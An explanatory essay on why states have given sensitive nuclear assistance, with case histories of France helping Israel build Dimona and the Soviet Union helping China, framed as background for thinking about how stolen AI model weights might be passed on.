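# State-sponsored nuclear assistance and proliferation networks, and what they imply for the spread of stolen AI models

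## What sensitive nuclear assistance is and why states might give it

Nuclear weapons have spread partly through help from one government to another. Since the 1950s, a number of states have imported some of what they needed from a country that was further along, rather than building everything themselves. The Soviet Union helped China, France helped Israel, and China helped Pakistan. Pakistan, or at least a network around the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, then supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Political scientists call the most dangerous kinds of this help "sensitive nuclear assistance", which means help with weapon design, weapons-grade material, or the plants that produce it. The party that passes the technology on is the supplier, and the party that gets it is the recipient.

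Outside help is seldom a state's only route to nuclear weapons. Ten states have acquired them since 1945 (South Africa later gave them up), and every one combined several routes, as Eliza Gheorghe (2019) points out in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*. Even the United States drew on cooperation with Britain and Canada. The Soviet Union had its own scientists, but it also had German scientists and facilities, and spies inside the American wartime bomb programme.

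Still, it is odd that states help at all, because the friendship may end and leave the supplier within reach of a weapon it helped to build. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) quotes the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who has made the most systematic attempt to explain such help, as writing that the resulting arsenal could one day "threaten the supplier's existence". A recipient can promise to stay friendly, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it has the weapon. Theorists call this a commitment problem, and it can prevent the two sides from reaching a deal. Even so, states quite often went ahead with nuclear assistance.

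Whoever steals an advanced AI model would face a similar choice. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are a file that the thief can keep, sell, give to an ally or publish. Such decisions have little history, but governments have often had to decide whether to pass on nuclear technology, including technology they had themselves received or stolen.

### Why fissile material is the hard part

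A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, such as enriched uranium or plutonium. Uranium has several isotopes, which are forms of the element that differ in weight, and nearly all natural uranium is one that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that can, often with fast-spinning machines called gas centrifuges. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, where it has formed from some of the uranium.

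Both kinds of plant also have civilian uses, since most power reactors run on lightly enriched uranium and some countries recycle plutonium as fuel. This overlap causes much of the trouble, because a government can buy an enrichment plant, truthfully say for years that it is for reactor fuel, and later use it to make uranium for weapons.

A weapon design is information, so a state that obtains a proven one can keep it and copy it indefinitely. Weapons-grade material has to be produced in a working plant. According to *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), specialists have long regarded acquiring this material as the most difficult step towards an arsenal. Iraq, the usual example, tried one enrichment method after another between 1981 and 1991 and spent many billions of dollars without getting a bomb. Designing a weapon is also hard, though, and Pakistan would probably have had great difficulty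 doing so without the design it got from China.

Outside help lets a state skip stages of design work and copy something that already works. The state can also draw on its supplier's tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and that documents don't convey. When China supplied enrichment technology to Pakistan in the early 1980s, for example, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational. Help may also save the recipient money, because suppliers with a strategic interest in the outcome have charged little or nothing. It also gives other governments less time to object. Kroenig writes that by the time American intelligence agencies understood how far Israel had got with French help, Washington had few options left.

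All of these examples come from programmes that succeeded, which is a reason for some caution. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery had argued in 2005 that recipients without deep experience would still struggle after the equipment arrived. Both positions give great weight to tacit knowledge, but they differ over how much of it a supplier can deliver. A crate of centrifuge parts and a plant with a foreign crew both count as help with enrichment, but they differ greatly in how much they help the recipient.

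### The treaty, the inspectors and the suppliers' group

Three institutions restrict nuclear assistance between willing suppliers and recipients. The central legal barrier is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Under the treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states commit to pursuing disarmament. The treaty also promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

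Two clauses of the NPT directly restrict suppliers. Under Article I, as published on the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), a nuclear-weapon state promises not to give nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help or encourage a state without them to build or obtain its own. Article III.2 forbids every party from supplying fissile material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards, which are inspections and accounting that check for military diversion.

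Together, these clauses allow a party to sell an enrichment plant to a non-nuclear-weapon state, as long as the purpose is peaceful and inspectors can track the material. The treaty also did not constrain several of the suppliers whose help mattered most. It did not exist when the Soviet Union began helping China in 1958 or when France was helping Israel, and Pakistan never joined.

The Nonproliferation Treaty is also under strain. The May 2026 review conference, the third in a row to end without an agreed document, apparently failed because the United States insisted on references to Iran's programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). By November, members of Iran's parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift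 in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its two jobs are somewhat in tension. It encourages and assists the peaceful use of atomic energy around the world, and it administers safeguards, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit.

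How much inspectors can see depends on which agreements a state has signed. A comprehensive agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material. India, Pakistan and Israel, which are outside the NPT, have item-specific agreements that cover only certain civil facilities, according to the Arms Control Association. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement, gives the IAEA more information and wider access. By the end of 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol in force, 47 had only the comprehensive agreement, and four had neither, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Inspectors can report that material is missing, but they cannot stop a government that has decided to take it.

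The third institution, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began as a response to India's explosion of a nuclear device in May 1974, which showed that states could misuse technology they had received for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven supplier governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London. The group now has 48 members, and the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) reprints the group's description of how it works.

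Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree by consensus on guidelines for exports. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export licences. Since 1992 members have required a recipient without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities before any significant new export. They made one large exception in 2008, which allows civil trade with India's safeguarded facilities. Exporters should take particular care with enrichment and reprocessing technology. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, gives the example of an extra condition that the recipient should have an Additional Protocol in place. The recipient must also promise not to pass the technology to a third government without the original supplier's consent. This promise addresses onward transfer, which is the passing on of technology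 that the holder itself received or stole. But a state that stole its designs never made the promise, so it binds only those that bought the technology openly and agreed to it.

### What counts as sensitive

Kroenig defines sensitive nuclear assistance as the international transfer, to a state without nuclear weapons, of the key materials and technologies needed to build an arsenal of them. It takes three forms:

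- help with the design and construction of nuclear weapons;
- the transfer of significant quantities of weapons-grade fissile material;
- help with building enrichment or reprocessing facilities that could produce such material, whether the supplier delivers a whole plant or only its key components.

Sensitive nuclear assistance does not include missiles or bombers, although an arsenal is of little use without some means of delivery. It also excludes scientific exchanges, uranium mining, fuel services, and research and power reactors. Apart from missiles and bombers, most of what the term excludes is civil nuclear cooperation, which means help with reactors, training, research or fuel for declared peaceful use.

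Kroenig concedes that the line between sensitive and other nuclear assistance is "often fuzzy in practice" but defends it by citing a fairly broad scientific consensus that enrichment and reprocessing plants are a direct proliferation danger while most civil technology is not. Gheorghe draws the line in the same place because a reactor makes plutonium only inside its spent fuel, and a state that cannot separate the plutonium has no material for a bomb.

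On this definition, and counting only transfers that at least two sources confirmed, Kroenig finds twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000: China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea. There were only six suppliers: France, the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan, Italy and Germany. France helped five of the twelve recipients. Most of the recipients have never built a nuclear weapon, including Japan, which got French help with reprocessing in 1971.

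The definition of sensitive nuclear assistance affects which theory looks right. The United States is missing from the list of suppliers, yet Britain took part in the American wartime programme and came out of it well placed to build its own bomb. In a review of *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig's book on the subject, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) observes that Kroenig's definition excludes this case, although the US government essentially accepted that a British bomb would follow. Leon Sigal raises the same case in another review of the book and adds that the definition shrinks an already small number of examples. Leaving Britain out favours Kroenig's theory, which implies that a very powerful state is unlikely to help an ally towards the bomb.

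### A strategic choice

That theory starts from the observation that nuclear weapons most threaten the states that could otherwise use force against the new owner. Kroenig (2010), *Exporting the Bomb*, a short essay adapted from a talk about the book, distinguishes these states by their power projection, the ability to fight on another state's territory. Power projection has to be judged for each pair of states, because a country may be powerful relative to its neighbour and weak relative to a state on another continent.

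When country X acquires nuclear weapons, invading it becomes too dangerous for a state that previously could have done so, and that state's threats to invade are no longer credible. If X's weapons set off a regional crisis, the powerful state may be drawn in because it has forces it could send. It must also devote diplomatic effort and intelligence resources to watching X. If X was an ally under its protection, X now needs that protection less. A state that could never have invaded X faces none of these problems, and it may even gain if X's weapons constrain a stronger country that it fears.

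Kroenig argues that three conditions each make sensitive nuclear assistance more likely. First, the supplier cannot project power over the recipient. Second, the two share an enemy, which the assistance will harm most. Third, the supplier does not depend on a superpower for its security, because superpowers have interests everywhere, oppose proliferation everywhere, and pressure the states that rely on them not to contribute to it.

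So the suppliers in these cases should have no superpower patron to offend, and they should help states that share a rival with them and are either far away or too strong for them to invade. A supplier's nuclear exports should also fall as its military reach grows, and a state should become free to export once its alliance with a superpower ends.

Soviet help for China fits the theory worst of the early cases, because the Soviet Union was a superpower that bordered China and could project power over it. According to Sigal, Kroenig treats the episode as a grudging attempt to strengthen an alliance against a common enemy, the United States. That may well be right, but it means that having a common enemy outweighed the ability to project power over China, and the theory doesn't predict when this will happen. Kroenig responds to awkward cases by saying that the theory is probabilistic, but Wellerstein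 finds it hard to see what that means for real decisions. With only a handful of suppliers, a theory that allows exceptions is difficult to refute by counting cases. A better test is whether the decision-makers gave the kinds of reasons Kroenig supposes, which requires archives to check.

### Money, allies and market share

The obvious alternative explanation is that suppliers need the money. A poor and isolated government, such as North Korea's, might sell anything that brings in foreign currency. If economic need drives assistance, suppliers should be short of cash when they sell, prices should be high, recipients should be those who can pay, and it should not matter much who the recipient's enemies are. Kroenig calls this view the conventional wisdom and rejects it as "essentially incorrect", partly on statistical grounds. Prices also count against it. The Soviet Union supplied China with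 key parts for its enrichment and reprocessing plants as a loan, which a government in financial trouble would not do. But a supplier may want payment in oil, missiles or a lucrative contract for something else, and a study based only on national income or trade figures could miss such a deal.

Governments also use nuclear technology to strengthen political ties. Matthew Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and argues that suppliers had three political aims: to strengthen allies, to draw closer to the enemies of their enemies, and, where the supplier was a democracy, to support other democracies. His argument is about civil cooperation. If it also holds for weapons technology, suppliers should help their formal allies, including weak ones they could easily coerce, and should gain influence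 over them in return.

Fuhrmann and Kroenig agree that states are more likely to help the enemies of their enemies. But Fuhrmann's reasoning suggests that a strong patron would help a weak client, while Kroenig's suggests it would not. The influence argument is harder to extend to weapons because a country with an imported power reactor may need fuel, parts and training from the supplier for decades, while a country with its own arsenal can more easily ignore its patron. Influence therefore seems a much better explanation of reactor sales than of weapon-design transfers, unless the supplier expects the recipient to stop short of a working bomb.

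Gheorghe focuses on the market rather than the individual supplier. The market consists of suppliers, buyers, and what she calls thwarters, the great powers that try to keep dangerous technology out of circulation. Buyers have limited budgets, so one supplier's sale is another's loss, and a buyer can play sellers off against each other. In Gheorghe's example, a buyer with ten possible suppliers can choose four to bid against each other in 210 ways. Competition leads sellers to cut prices and offer more capable equipment. They also relax the conditions of use, because a seller who insists on strict safeguards loses the contract to one who does not. Kroenig's supplier wants the recipient to have the bomb, or at least does not mind, while Gheorghe's overlooks the risk of proliferation to win the contract.

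The thwarters can respond by forming a cartel, in which suppliers agree on common rules so that buyers can't play them off against each other. Whether they succeed depends on how many great powers there are and how intensely they compete. Gheorghe expects proliferation to be fastest when several great powers compete intensely and slowest when there is only one great power. Between these extremes, he expects it to be fastest with two powers competing intensely, then several competing mildly, then two competing mildly.

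Gheorghe's theory predicts that suppliers will give sensitive nuclear assistance when several of them are competing for the same buyer, loosen their terms as they compete, and stop when the great powers cooperate. Her more recent book, *Market of Doom*, warns that the conditions for this competition are returning as power again spreads among several states.

The pattern broadly fits, since seven of the ten nuclear-armed states emerged between 1945 and 1974, only two between 1975 and 1990, and one after that. However, the seven include the United States and Britain, and Gheorghe does not list either among the states that the nuclear market helped.

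A bigger problem for Gheorghe's argument is that the Nuclear Suppliers Group may not have worked as a cartel. She describes the group as highly effective, gives it much of the credit for the slowdown after 1975, and holds that in a cartel a single objection is enough to stop a transfer. But in the document that the IAEA circulated, the group says that it has no mechanism for limiting supply, that it takes no collective decisions on licences, and that it was "not active" between 1978 and 1991, although its guidelines stayed in place. Perhaps published guidelines and American pressure were enough without meetings. In that case the pressure caused the slowdown, and the explanation is close to Kroenig's third condition.

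Her figures also cover only whole facilities. They exclude trade in components and sales by anyone other than a state, so they are a poor guide to a smuggling network that dealt in centrifuge parts. She also argues that fear of rivals affects even a negotiation with a single seller, which makes it hard to say what a case without competition would look like. Competition probably explains open civil trade, where governments bid in public, better than it explains other kinds of assistance. Jeffrey Lantis found support for this in the civil cooperation agreements of the so-called nuclear renaissance of the 2000s. Bids for market share explained their terms at least as well as strategic goals did, and in several cases there seemed to be little or no strategic motive.

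### People acting on their own

Governments consist of people with their own interests, and some of them control valuable things, but the explanations so far have treated the supplier as a single actor. Wellerstein raises this issue about Pakistan, where it is unclear whose strategy to reconstruct. A sum that is tiny in a national budget may be very tempting to a scientist or a general, so an economic motive could be decisive even when the national accounts show no trace of it.

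If officials or scientists acted beyond their government's control, we should find payments to individuals, no decision by top leaders, customers who share no common enemy, and an end to the trade once the government found out and was able to stop it. If the transfers were government policy, we should find military transport, official visits, and perhaps something of value going to the state.

Kroenig maintains that Pakistan's exports between 1987 and 2002 were state-sponsored "according to any reasonable definition of the term", because heads of state and army chiefs actively supported them. This judgement matters because Pakistan supplied three of the twelve recipients. Wellerstein accepts that very high levels of the Pakistani state were involved to some degree, and doubts only that their involvement amounted to a strategy. In practice, there are many degrees of involvement between ordering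 a sale and failing to prevent one, and a government that wants to be able to deny everything has good reason to stay within that range.

### The supplier's choice as an inequality

One can put most of these considerations on a single scale. A supplier will help if

**harm to a shared enemy + payment > lost freedom of action + expected punishment**

The formula simplifies Kroenig's reasoning and extends it to allow for the rival accounts. Nobody can measure the terms precisely, but it helps to be clear about what each includes.

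*Harm to a shared enemy* is the supplier's gain when a rival faces a newly armed opponent. This gain is large when the supplier fears the rival and cannot deal with it alone, and zero when the supplier and recipient have no enemy in common.

*Payment* covers money, goods, technology and political favours given in return for assistance. It also includes the influence Fuhrmann describes, since the supplier hopes to receive the recipient's loyalty over many years.

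The main drawback for the supplier in Kroenig's theory is *lost freedom of action*, meaning the interventions and threats it must give up once the recipient has the bomb. A supplier that could never have invaded the recipient loses almost nothing this way. But the category also naturally includes the danger from the opening puzzle, that the recipient may one day turn on its benefactor, though Kroenig says less about it. Even a weak supplier can be a target, and the danger could be considerable if the recipient is a neighbour whose friendship might not last.

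*Expected punishment* is the chance that others find out and act, multiplied by the damage they would do. It depends on how secret the transfer is, how much the supplier needs a superpower's protection, and whether the superpower cares enough to follow through, which is far from certain. Sigal points out that the United States never put stopping Pakistan's bomb ahead of Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, but pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard and successfully. All three countries were seeking the bomb rather than supplying it, but a supplier would have had reason to consider these cases when guessing how it would be treated.

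One refinement is worth the trouble. The first and third terms matter only in so far as the help makes a difference. Write *p* for the amount by which the help raises the recipient's chance of getting the bomb, *h* for the harm that a successful bomb would do to the shared enemy, and *f* for the freedom of action that it would cost the supplier. Write *P* for the payment, *q* for the chance of punishment and *s* for its severity. The condition becomes

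*p*(*h* − *f*) + *P* > *qs*

When *h* is greater than *f*, the supplier wants *p* to be as high as possible, so it should send engineers with the equipment and keep them there until the plant runs. A supplier motivated by the payment *P* only needs to keep the customer satisfied until the money arrives, and has little reason to care whether the machines work. The quality of the help is therefore some evidence of the supplier's motive.

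Competition among suppliers also affects *p*. If the buyer can get the same plant from someone else, one supplier's refusal changes very little, so *p* is small and the decision depends on whether the payment outweighs the punishment. A familiar excuse for such sales is that the buyer would have got the plant anyway, which may be true when there are many suppliers.

An individual who sells nuclear assistance on the side keeps the payment, while the country loses freedom of action and takes most of the punishment. A transfer that would be foolish for the state can therefore be well worth making for someone with access.

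## France and Israel, 1956 to 1967

French nuclear help for Israel began as a government decision, backed by the prime minister, foreign minister and defence minister in 1956 and 1957. Some of the people below them continued it after a later government decided against it. Few French documents on the subject are public, so much of the story comes from American archives and participants' recollections decades later. These sources don't always agree.

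### From a research reactor to Dimona

In 1955 David Ben-Gurion, who had just returned as Israel's prime minister, ordered a secret study of whether Israel could build the means to make nuclear explosives. He assigned it to Shimon Peres, the director general of the defence ministry. Ernst David Bergmann, the chemist who chaired Israel's atomic energy commission, wanted to rely on Israeli science, but Peres wanted to buy as complete a package as possible from a foreign supplier (Cohen and Burr, 2015, *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*).

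Israel first sought help from the United States. In 1956 Bergmann asked for a reactor that could produce plutonium, but he dropped the request when American officials insisted on strict safeguards. Israel settled for a very small American research reactor at Soreq, which started up in June 1960. Kroenig writes that in 1958 the programme consisted only of this reactor and a commission, but that understates what the scientists had done. A few years earlier Bergmann had sold the French Atomic Energy Commission a method of extracting uranium from poor ores, for about 60 million old francs. Bertrand Goldschmidt, later the French commission's head of foreign relations, described the sale in *Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt by Avner Cohen* (1993).

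The political opening came in July 1956, when Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal. France was already fighting a war in Algeria against rebels whom Nasser supported, and it had agreed in June to sell Israel arms. In September the two countries' atomic commissions agreed in principle on a small research reactor. Goldschmidt remembered the Israelis saying that the United States would probably offer the security guarantee it had always refused once it saw Israel moving towards nuclear independence.

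In late October 1956, French, British and Israeli leaders met secretly at Sèvres, near Paris, to plan an attack on Egypt. Peres, in *How Israel Went Nuclear*, recalls asking the French foreign and defence ministers for a reactor while officers in the next room drafted the war plan. He says the ministers agreed within minutes. Cohen and Burr also say top-level approval came at Sèvres, but The Jerusalem Post's *The French connection and Israel's alleged nuclear prowess* casts doubt on whether there was even an informal deal.

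The deal at that point was modest and included no reprocessing plant. Then the Suez campaign collapsed under American and Soviet pressure, including Soviet threats of rocket attacks. Over the next year Peres negotiated for a much larger reactor, roughly the kind that France was using at Marcoule to make its own plutonium.

Peres nearly lost the deal at the end, when Prime Minister Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury fell from power before he could sign. Peres writes that he went to see him the next morning, and that Bourgès-Maunoury wrote a letter approving the deal and backdated it by a day. The Center for Israel Education dates this letter to 1 October 1957. Cohen and Burr give both 3 October and 30 October for the agreement itself. There were several documents, which may explain some of the confusion.

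### What France supplied

The new site was near Dimona, in the Negev desert. French companies built the reactor and, underneath the site, a reprocessing plant six storeys deep. Very few people on either side knew about the plant. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) calls it "a secret within a secret". Israel obtained it through a separate contract with Saint-Gobain, which had built the equivalent French plant at Marcoule. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, Francis Perrin, the scientific head of the French commission, later confirmed that the whole complex was for weapons from the start.

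France also trained the people who would run the reactor. Peres recruited young engineers from the Technion, a technical university in Haifa, and sent them to France to study. His choice for project manager, Manes Pratt, protested that he did not know what a reactor looked like, so Peres sent him to France for three months too.

The reactor needed heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and Israel bought it from Norway rather than France. The 20 tons sold in 1959 came from surplus stock in Britain. Norwegian diplomats insisted on a promise of peaceful use and a right of inspection, but neither kept the heavy water out of a weapons programme.

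It is much less clear whether France also helped with the bomb itself. Kroenig says France transferred a weapon design to Israel and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. The Jerusalem Post reports that a biography of Peres describes a secret early agreement to cooperate on weapons research. In November 1960 the American secretary of state, Christian Herter, told the British ambassador that France might be providing the know-how for crude bombs, but called the reports unconfirmed.

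The two French officials whom Cohen interviewed were doubtful. Goldschmidt said he had always wondered where Israel got its design, and thought such help would have been impossible once Charles de Gaulle took power in 1958. In *Interview with André Finkelstein by Avner Cohen* (1993), his colleague Finkelstein said he did not believe that Israelis had attended the tests. But both men worked on the commission's international affairs, not on weapons, and both admitted that they were not sure. France did not test a bomb of its own until February 1960, so anything it handed over before then was unproven. The reprocessing plant alone is enough to make this sensitive nuclear assistance, whichever side of the dispute is right, but the dispute does affect how much of the final bomb can be considered Israeli work.

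Kroenig also dates the start of the assistance to 1958 in one place and 1959 in another. Both dates are later than the agreement and presumably refer to when the work began.

### De Gaulle tries to stop it

De Gaulle returned to power in June 1958, but work at Dimona went on for two more years without much interference. Goldschmidt guessed that Jacques Soustelle, the minister then responsible for atomic energy and a strong supporter of Israel, had kept control of the matter himself. In 1960 the foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, finally persuaded de Gaulle to act. France would finish the reactor but stop work on the reprocessing plant.

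The order had less effect than one might expect. Finkelstein told Cohen he had heard from the man running the French company on the project that Paris instructed the company to dismiss its staff, and that the Israelis set up another company the same day and hired them all. Peres also reached an understanding with Couve de Murville that government assistance would end but Saint-Gobain would complete its contracts. Goldschmidt, however, thought that equipment deliveries had stopped, and said he didn't know how the Israelis had managed to continue.

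Finkelstein suspected that de Gaulle knew the work was continuing and needed only to be seen to oppose it. That is possible, but Finkelstein was guessing without first-hand knowledge. Either way, Kroenig's figure of seven years of sustained French assistance, from 1958 to 1965, combines a few years of help from the French state with later work by French companies and individuals, who were finishing a job the state had officially abandoned.

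### What France gained

Kroenig argues that France helped Israel because the two countries shared an enemy. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, he says that France, bogged down in Algeria, saw an advantage in an Israeli bomb that would limit Nasser's ambitions. The timing is good evidence for this. The first nuclear agreement came two months after Nasser took the Suez Canal, and de Gaulle tried to end the help when he wanted peace in Algeria and better relations with Arab governments. Finkelstein also mentioned the Algerian war and the strong feeling against the Arab world that accompanied it.

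This theory has two difficulties. First, neither Finkelstein nor Goldschmidt recalled a minister arguing that an Israeli bomb would constrain Nasser, which is the theory's central argument. France could have armed Israel out of anger at Nasser without calculating what an Israeli arsenal would do ten years later. Second, other military cooperation with Israel continued under de Gaulle and in some respects grew closer, so he had not turned away from Israel in general. He may have thought that no country should share nuclear weapons technology, even with a friend.

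France also only loosely fits Kroenig's condition of independence from a superpower. It belonged to NATO, and François de Rose, the diplomat in charge of atomic affairs, called the project "madness" and asked what the Americans would say. The foreign minister, Christian Pineau, overruled him. In 1957 Pineau himself objected at the last minute that the agreement might become public, which suggests that ministers feared punishment and relied on secrecy to avoid it.

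Money mattered more than Kroenig's account implies. Finkelstein remembered the price as "terribly high", and said that Guy Mollet, the prime minister in 1956, had insisted on it. Israel had to buy two dilapidated ships as part of the payment. The French commission took a large cash bonus for its know-how, and Finkelstein thought that its administrative head, Pierre Guillaumat, supported the project just to make money. This evidence counts against the claim that suppliers with strategic motives charge little or nothing. Still, a high price doesn't show that France sold for the money. Mollet seems to have agreed to sell first and then tried to get as much as he could for it, and France later gave Israel a $10 million line of credit, which a government desperate for cash would be unlikely to do.

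The commission wanted prestige as well. Goldschmidt told Cohen that an atomic agency earned respect by selling a reactor abroad, as Canada had just done with great publicity in India. Guillaumat regretted only that he could not announce the sale. The manufacturer had insisted on secrecy because it feared an Arab blacklist.

Mollet reportedly said more than once that he owed Israel something after Suez, where France had encouraged an invasion that ended in a forced withdrawal. In a documentary described by Fox News, Abel Thomas, a former French defence official, says that after the Soviet threats Perrin told Mollet to supply Israel with a nuclear bomb. Goldschmidt, however, recalled that Perrin was happy to help with a reactor but held out for days or weeks before approving the reprocessing plant. Guilt over Suez could well explain why a small reactor turned into a plutonium complex during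 the year after the September 1956 agreement, though not the agreement itself, which came before the war.

Scientific ties explain less of France's decision to help Israel. They gave Bergmann a hearing in Paris and gave the French some confidence in Israeli competence, but Goldschmidt saw nothing really political in them before 1956. France was not trading its help for expertise either. The army's representative on the commission argued that Israel would pass on secrets from Jewish physicists in America, but Finkelstein called that argument stupid, and he and Goldschmidt both denied that France received anything of scientific importance.

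Officials acting on their own mattered mainly at two moments, when Bourgès-Maunoury signed for a government he no longer led and when the project continued after de Gaulle ordered an end to it. The original decision can be explained without them. France probably considered the request mainly because of its hostility to Nasser, and agreed to so much mainly because of Suez. Payment and prestige then gave the commission and the companies their own reasons to continue.

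### Why Washington was late

American officials had several chances to find out earlier. In April 1958 Bergmann mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor to an embassy official, and intelligence analysts assumed he meant Soreq. In June 1959 Norway told an American official about the heavy water, but the memorandum never reached senior officials. The embassy learned of the French project only in the summer of 1960, from an employee of the American company building the Soreq reactor. That September an Israeli official was asked about the construction site during a helicopter tour and improvised, saying it was a textile plant.

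*1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes how an American intelligence committee concluded on 2 December that the site would include a reprocessing plant. Two weeks later Couve de Murville admitted to Herter that France had helped to build the reactor, and said that any plutonium would go to France. When Herter asked who was paying, Couve de Murville said he assumed the money came from the United States. His assumption had some basis, since Peres writes that private donors around the world covered half the cost of the reactor, and American officials suspected that some of the money came from tax-deductible charitable donations.

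President Eisenhower had only weeks left in office. His officials were furious but kept their public response mild. They asked for answers, scientific visits and IAEA safeguards. They also considered withholding economic aid but apparently never did. Ben-Gurion told parliament that the reactor was for peaceful purposes only.

An internal review in January 1961 found that the agencies could have understood the project at least a year earlier from information they already held. Others have doubted that incompetence explains the delay. A former photographic analyst recalled that Eisenhower saw pictures of the excavations in 1958 and did not react.

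Cohen and Burr argue that if Washington had discovered the project a year or two earlier, it might have ended it by pressing France and Norway while the project was still fragile. Pressure would probably have worked on Norway, which was nervous about publicity. French ministers might well have refused in 1957, so soon after Suez, but de Gaulle might have welcomed a reason to end French help in 1958.

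President Kennedy applied much more pressure, and in 1963 he forced Israel to accept regular American visits to Dimona. By then he was pressing Israel itself, which already had the designs and the trained staff. The staff at Dimona spent weeks disguising the site before each visit, and the American teams never found the reprocessing plant, which Israel completed in 1965. In February 1967 Israeli informants told the American embassy that the plant either existed or was nearly finished, and that Israel was six to eight weeks from a bomb. Inspectors visited in April and reported that there was no such plant. In 1969 President Nixon accepted Israel's undeclared arsenal in a secret understanding with the prime minister, Golda Meir.

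### How long it took

Israel began producing weapons-grade plutonium in 1966. Cohen and Burr recount, from testimony published only in 2017, that it assembled two or three devices just before the war of June 1967. That was less than ten years after the agreement with France and about nine years after construction began. When Peres and Bergmann first made their case in Paris, Goldschmidt had vaguely imagined that it would take ten or fifteen years.

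Construction took most of the time. The reprocessing plant was ready about seven years after digging began at Dimona, and Israel had a weapon about two years later. American analysts had expected plutonium by 1963 or 1964, so de Gaulle's withdrawal may have delayed Israel by a couple of years. It did not stop the programme, which had capable scientists of its own and French contractors willing to finish the work.

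## From the Soviet Union to China, and from China to Pakistan

The Soviet Union also cut off its help before China had a bomb, and China, like Israel, finished the work without its supplier. China later became a supplier itself and almost certainly gave Pakistan both weapons-grade uranium and a weapon design. Kroenig suggests that much of the history of proliferation can be read as a chain of recipients becoming suppliers, and this is the clearest example.

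### Why Khrushchev agreed

Stalin offered to protect China with Soviet nuclear weapons but refused to share how to make them. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, gradually relented. In October 1954, Mao Zedong told him that China was interested in nuclear weapons. Khrushchev was surprised and replied that China should spend its money on the economy and rely on Soviet protection. Still, he offered a small research reactor, as Shen and Xia recount in *Between Aid and Restriction* (2012), which draws on newly opened Chinese archives.

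Soviet scientists were more eager to help. Six months before Mao's request, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, had proposed sending China a reactor, particle accelerators, heavy water and uranium. According to *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"* (Ichikawa, 2019), he saw this as an answer to American nuclear aid in Western Europe. In a second letter, Kurchatov and his colleagues also mentioned the uranium deposits of China, Poland and Czechoslovakia.

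From 1955 the Soviet Union helped China build a reactor, look for uranium and train physicists, many of them at a new institute in Dubna, near Moscow. This was civil cooperation, but Mao meant it to lead to a bomb. His party's leaders had approved a weapons programme at a secret meeting in January 1955.

The Soviet Union moved on to sensitive nuclear assistance in 1957. In June Khrushchev defeated a group of rivals in the Soviet leadership, but he still had many enemies and wanted the support of other communist parties. He sent a senior colleague to China in early July, and Mao backed Khrushchev. On 22 July the chief Soviet adviser in Beijing told the Chinese that Moscow would help with the weapons they had been asking for. Under an agreement of 15 October, the Soviet Union promised equipment for an enrichment plant, uranium to start it, missiles, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with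 blueprints.

Shen and Xia conclude that Khrushchev was repaying a political debt. The sequence of events supports them, but they infer his motive from the timing and quote no document in which he states it. Ichikawa also mentions a secret agreement of 15 May 1957 to supply a model bomb, which would predate the June crisis. The date may be a mistake for 15 October. If it is correct, the debt must have been older, perhaps owed for China's help during the Polish and Hungarian crises of 1956.

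The benefit in the supplier's inequality was political support. Much of it went to Khrushchev personally, while the Soviet state took the risk of a nuclear-armed neighbour. This may be why Moscow helped China, even though the case fits Kroenig's theory badly.

### What arrived in China

A former Chinese vice-minister recalled that more than 1,000 Soviet specialists worked in the ministry that ran the nuclear industry, while Russian sources put the number at 640. The specialists chose sites, installed machinery and taught Chinese technicians to run it. In the summer of 1958, designers from the main Soviet weapons laboratory spent about six weeks in China, lecturing on how an atomic bomb works and how to assemble one. China therefore received help with both weapon design and enrichment, although the Soviet Union never delivered the sample bomb.

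This help had limits. The lecturers could discuss only a design from 1951, and each could discuss only the part he was responsible for. Soviet leaders turned down a proposal to share a more advanced design. Some advisers had no instructions about what was secret and, fearing punishment, told the Chinese only what had already been in the newspapers. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the Chinese programme, thought Moscow wanted to stay well ahead and hand over only outdated equipment.

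Many of the scientists freely shared what they were allowed to, and Khrushchev later claimed to have kept no secrets from the Chinese. But the restrictions are what one would expect from a government that was helping out of obligation and did not much want its neighbour to have the bomb.

### The sample bomb

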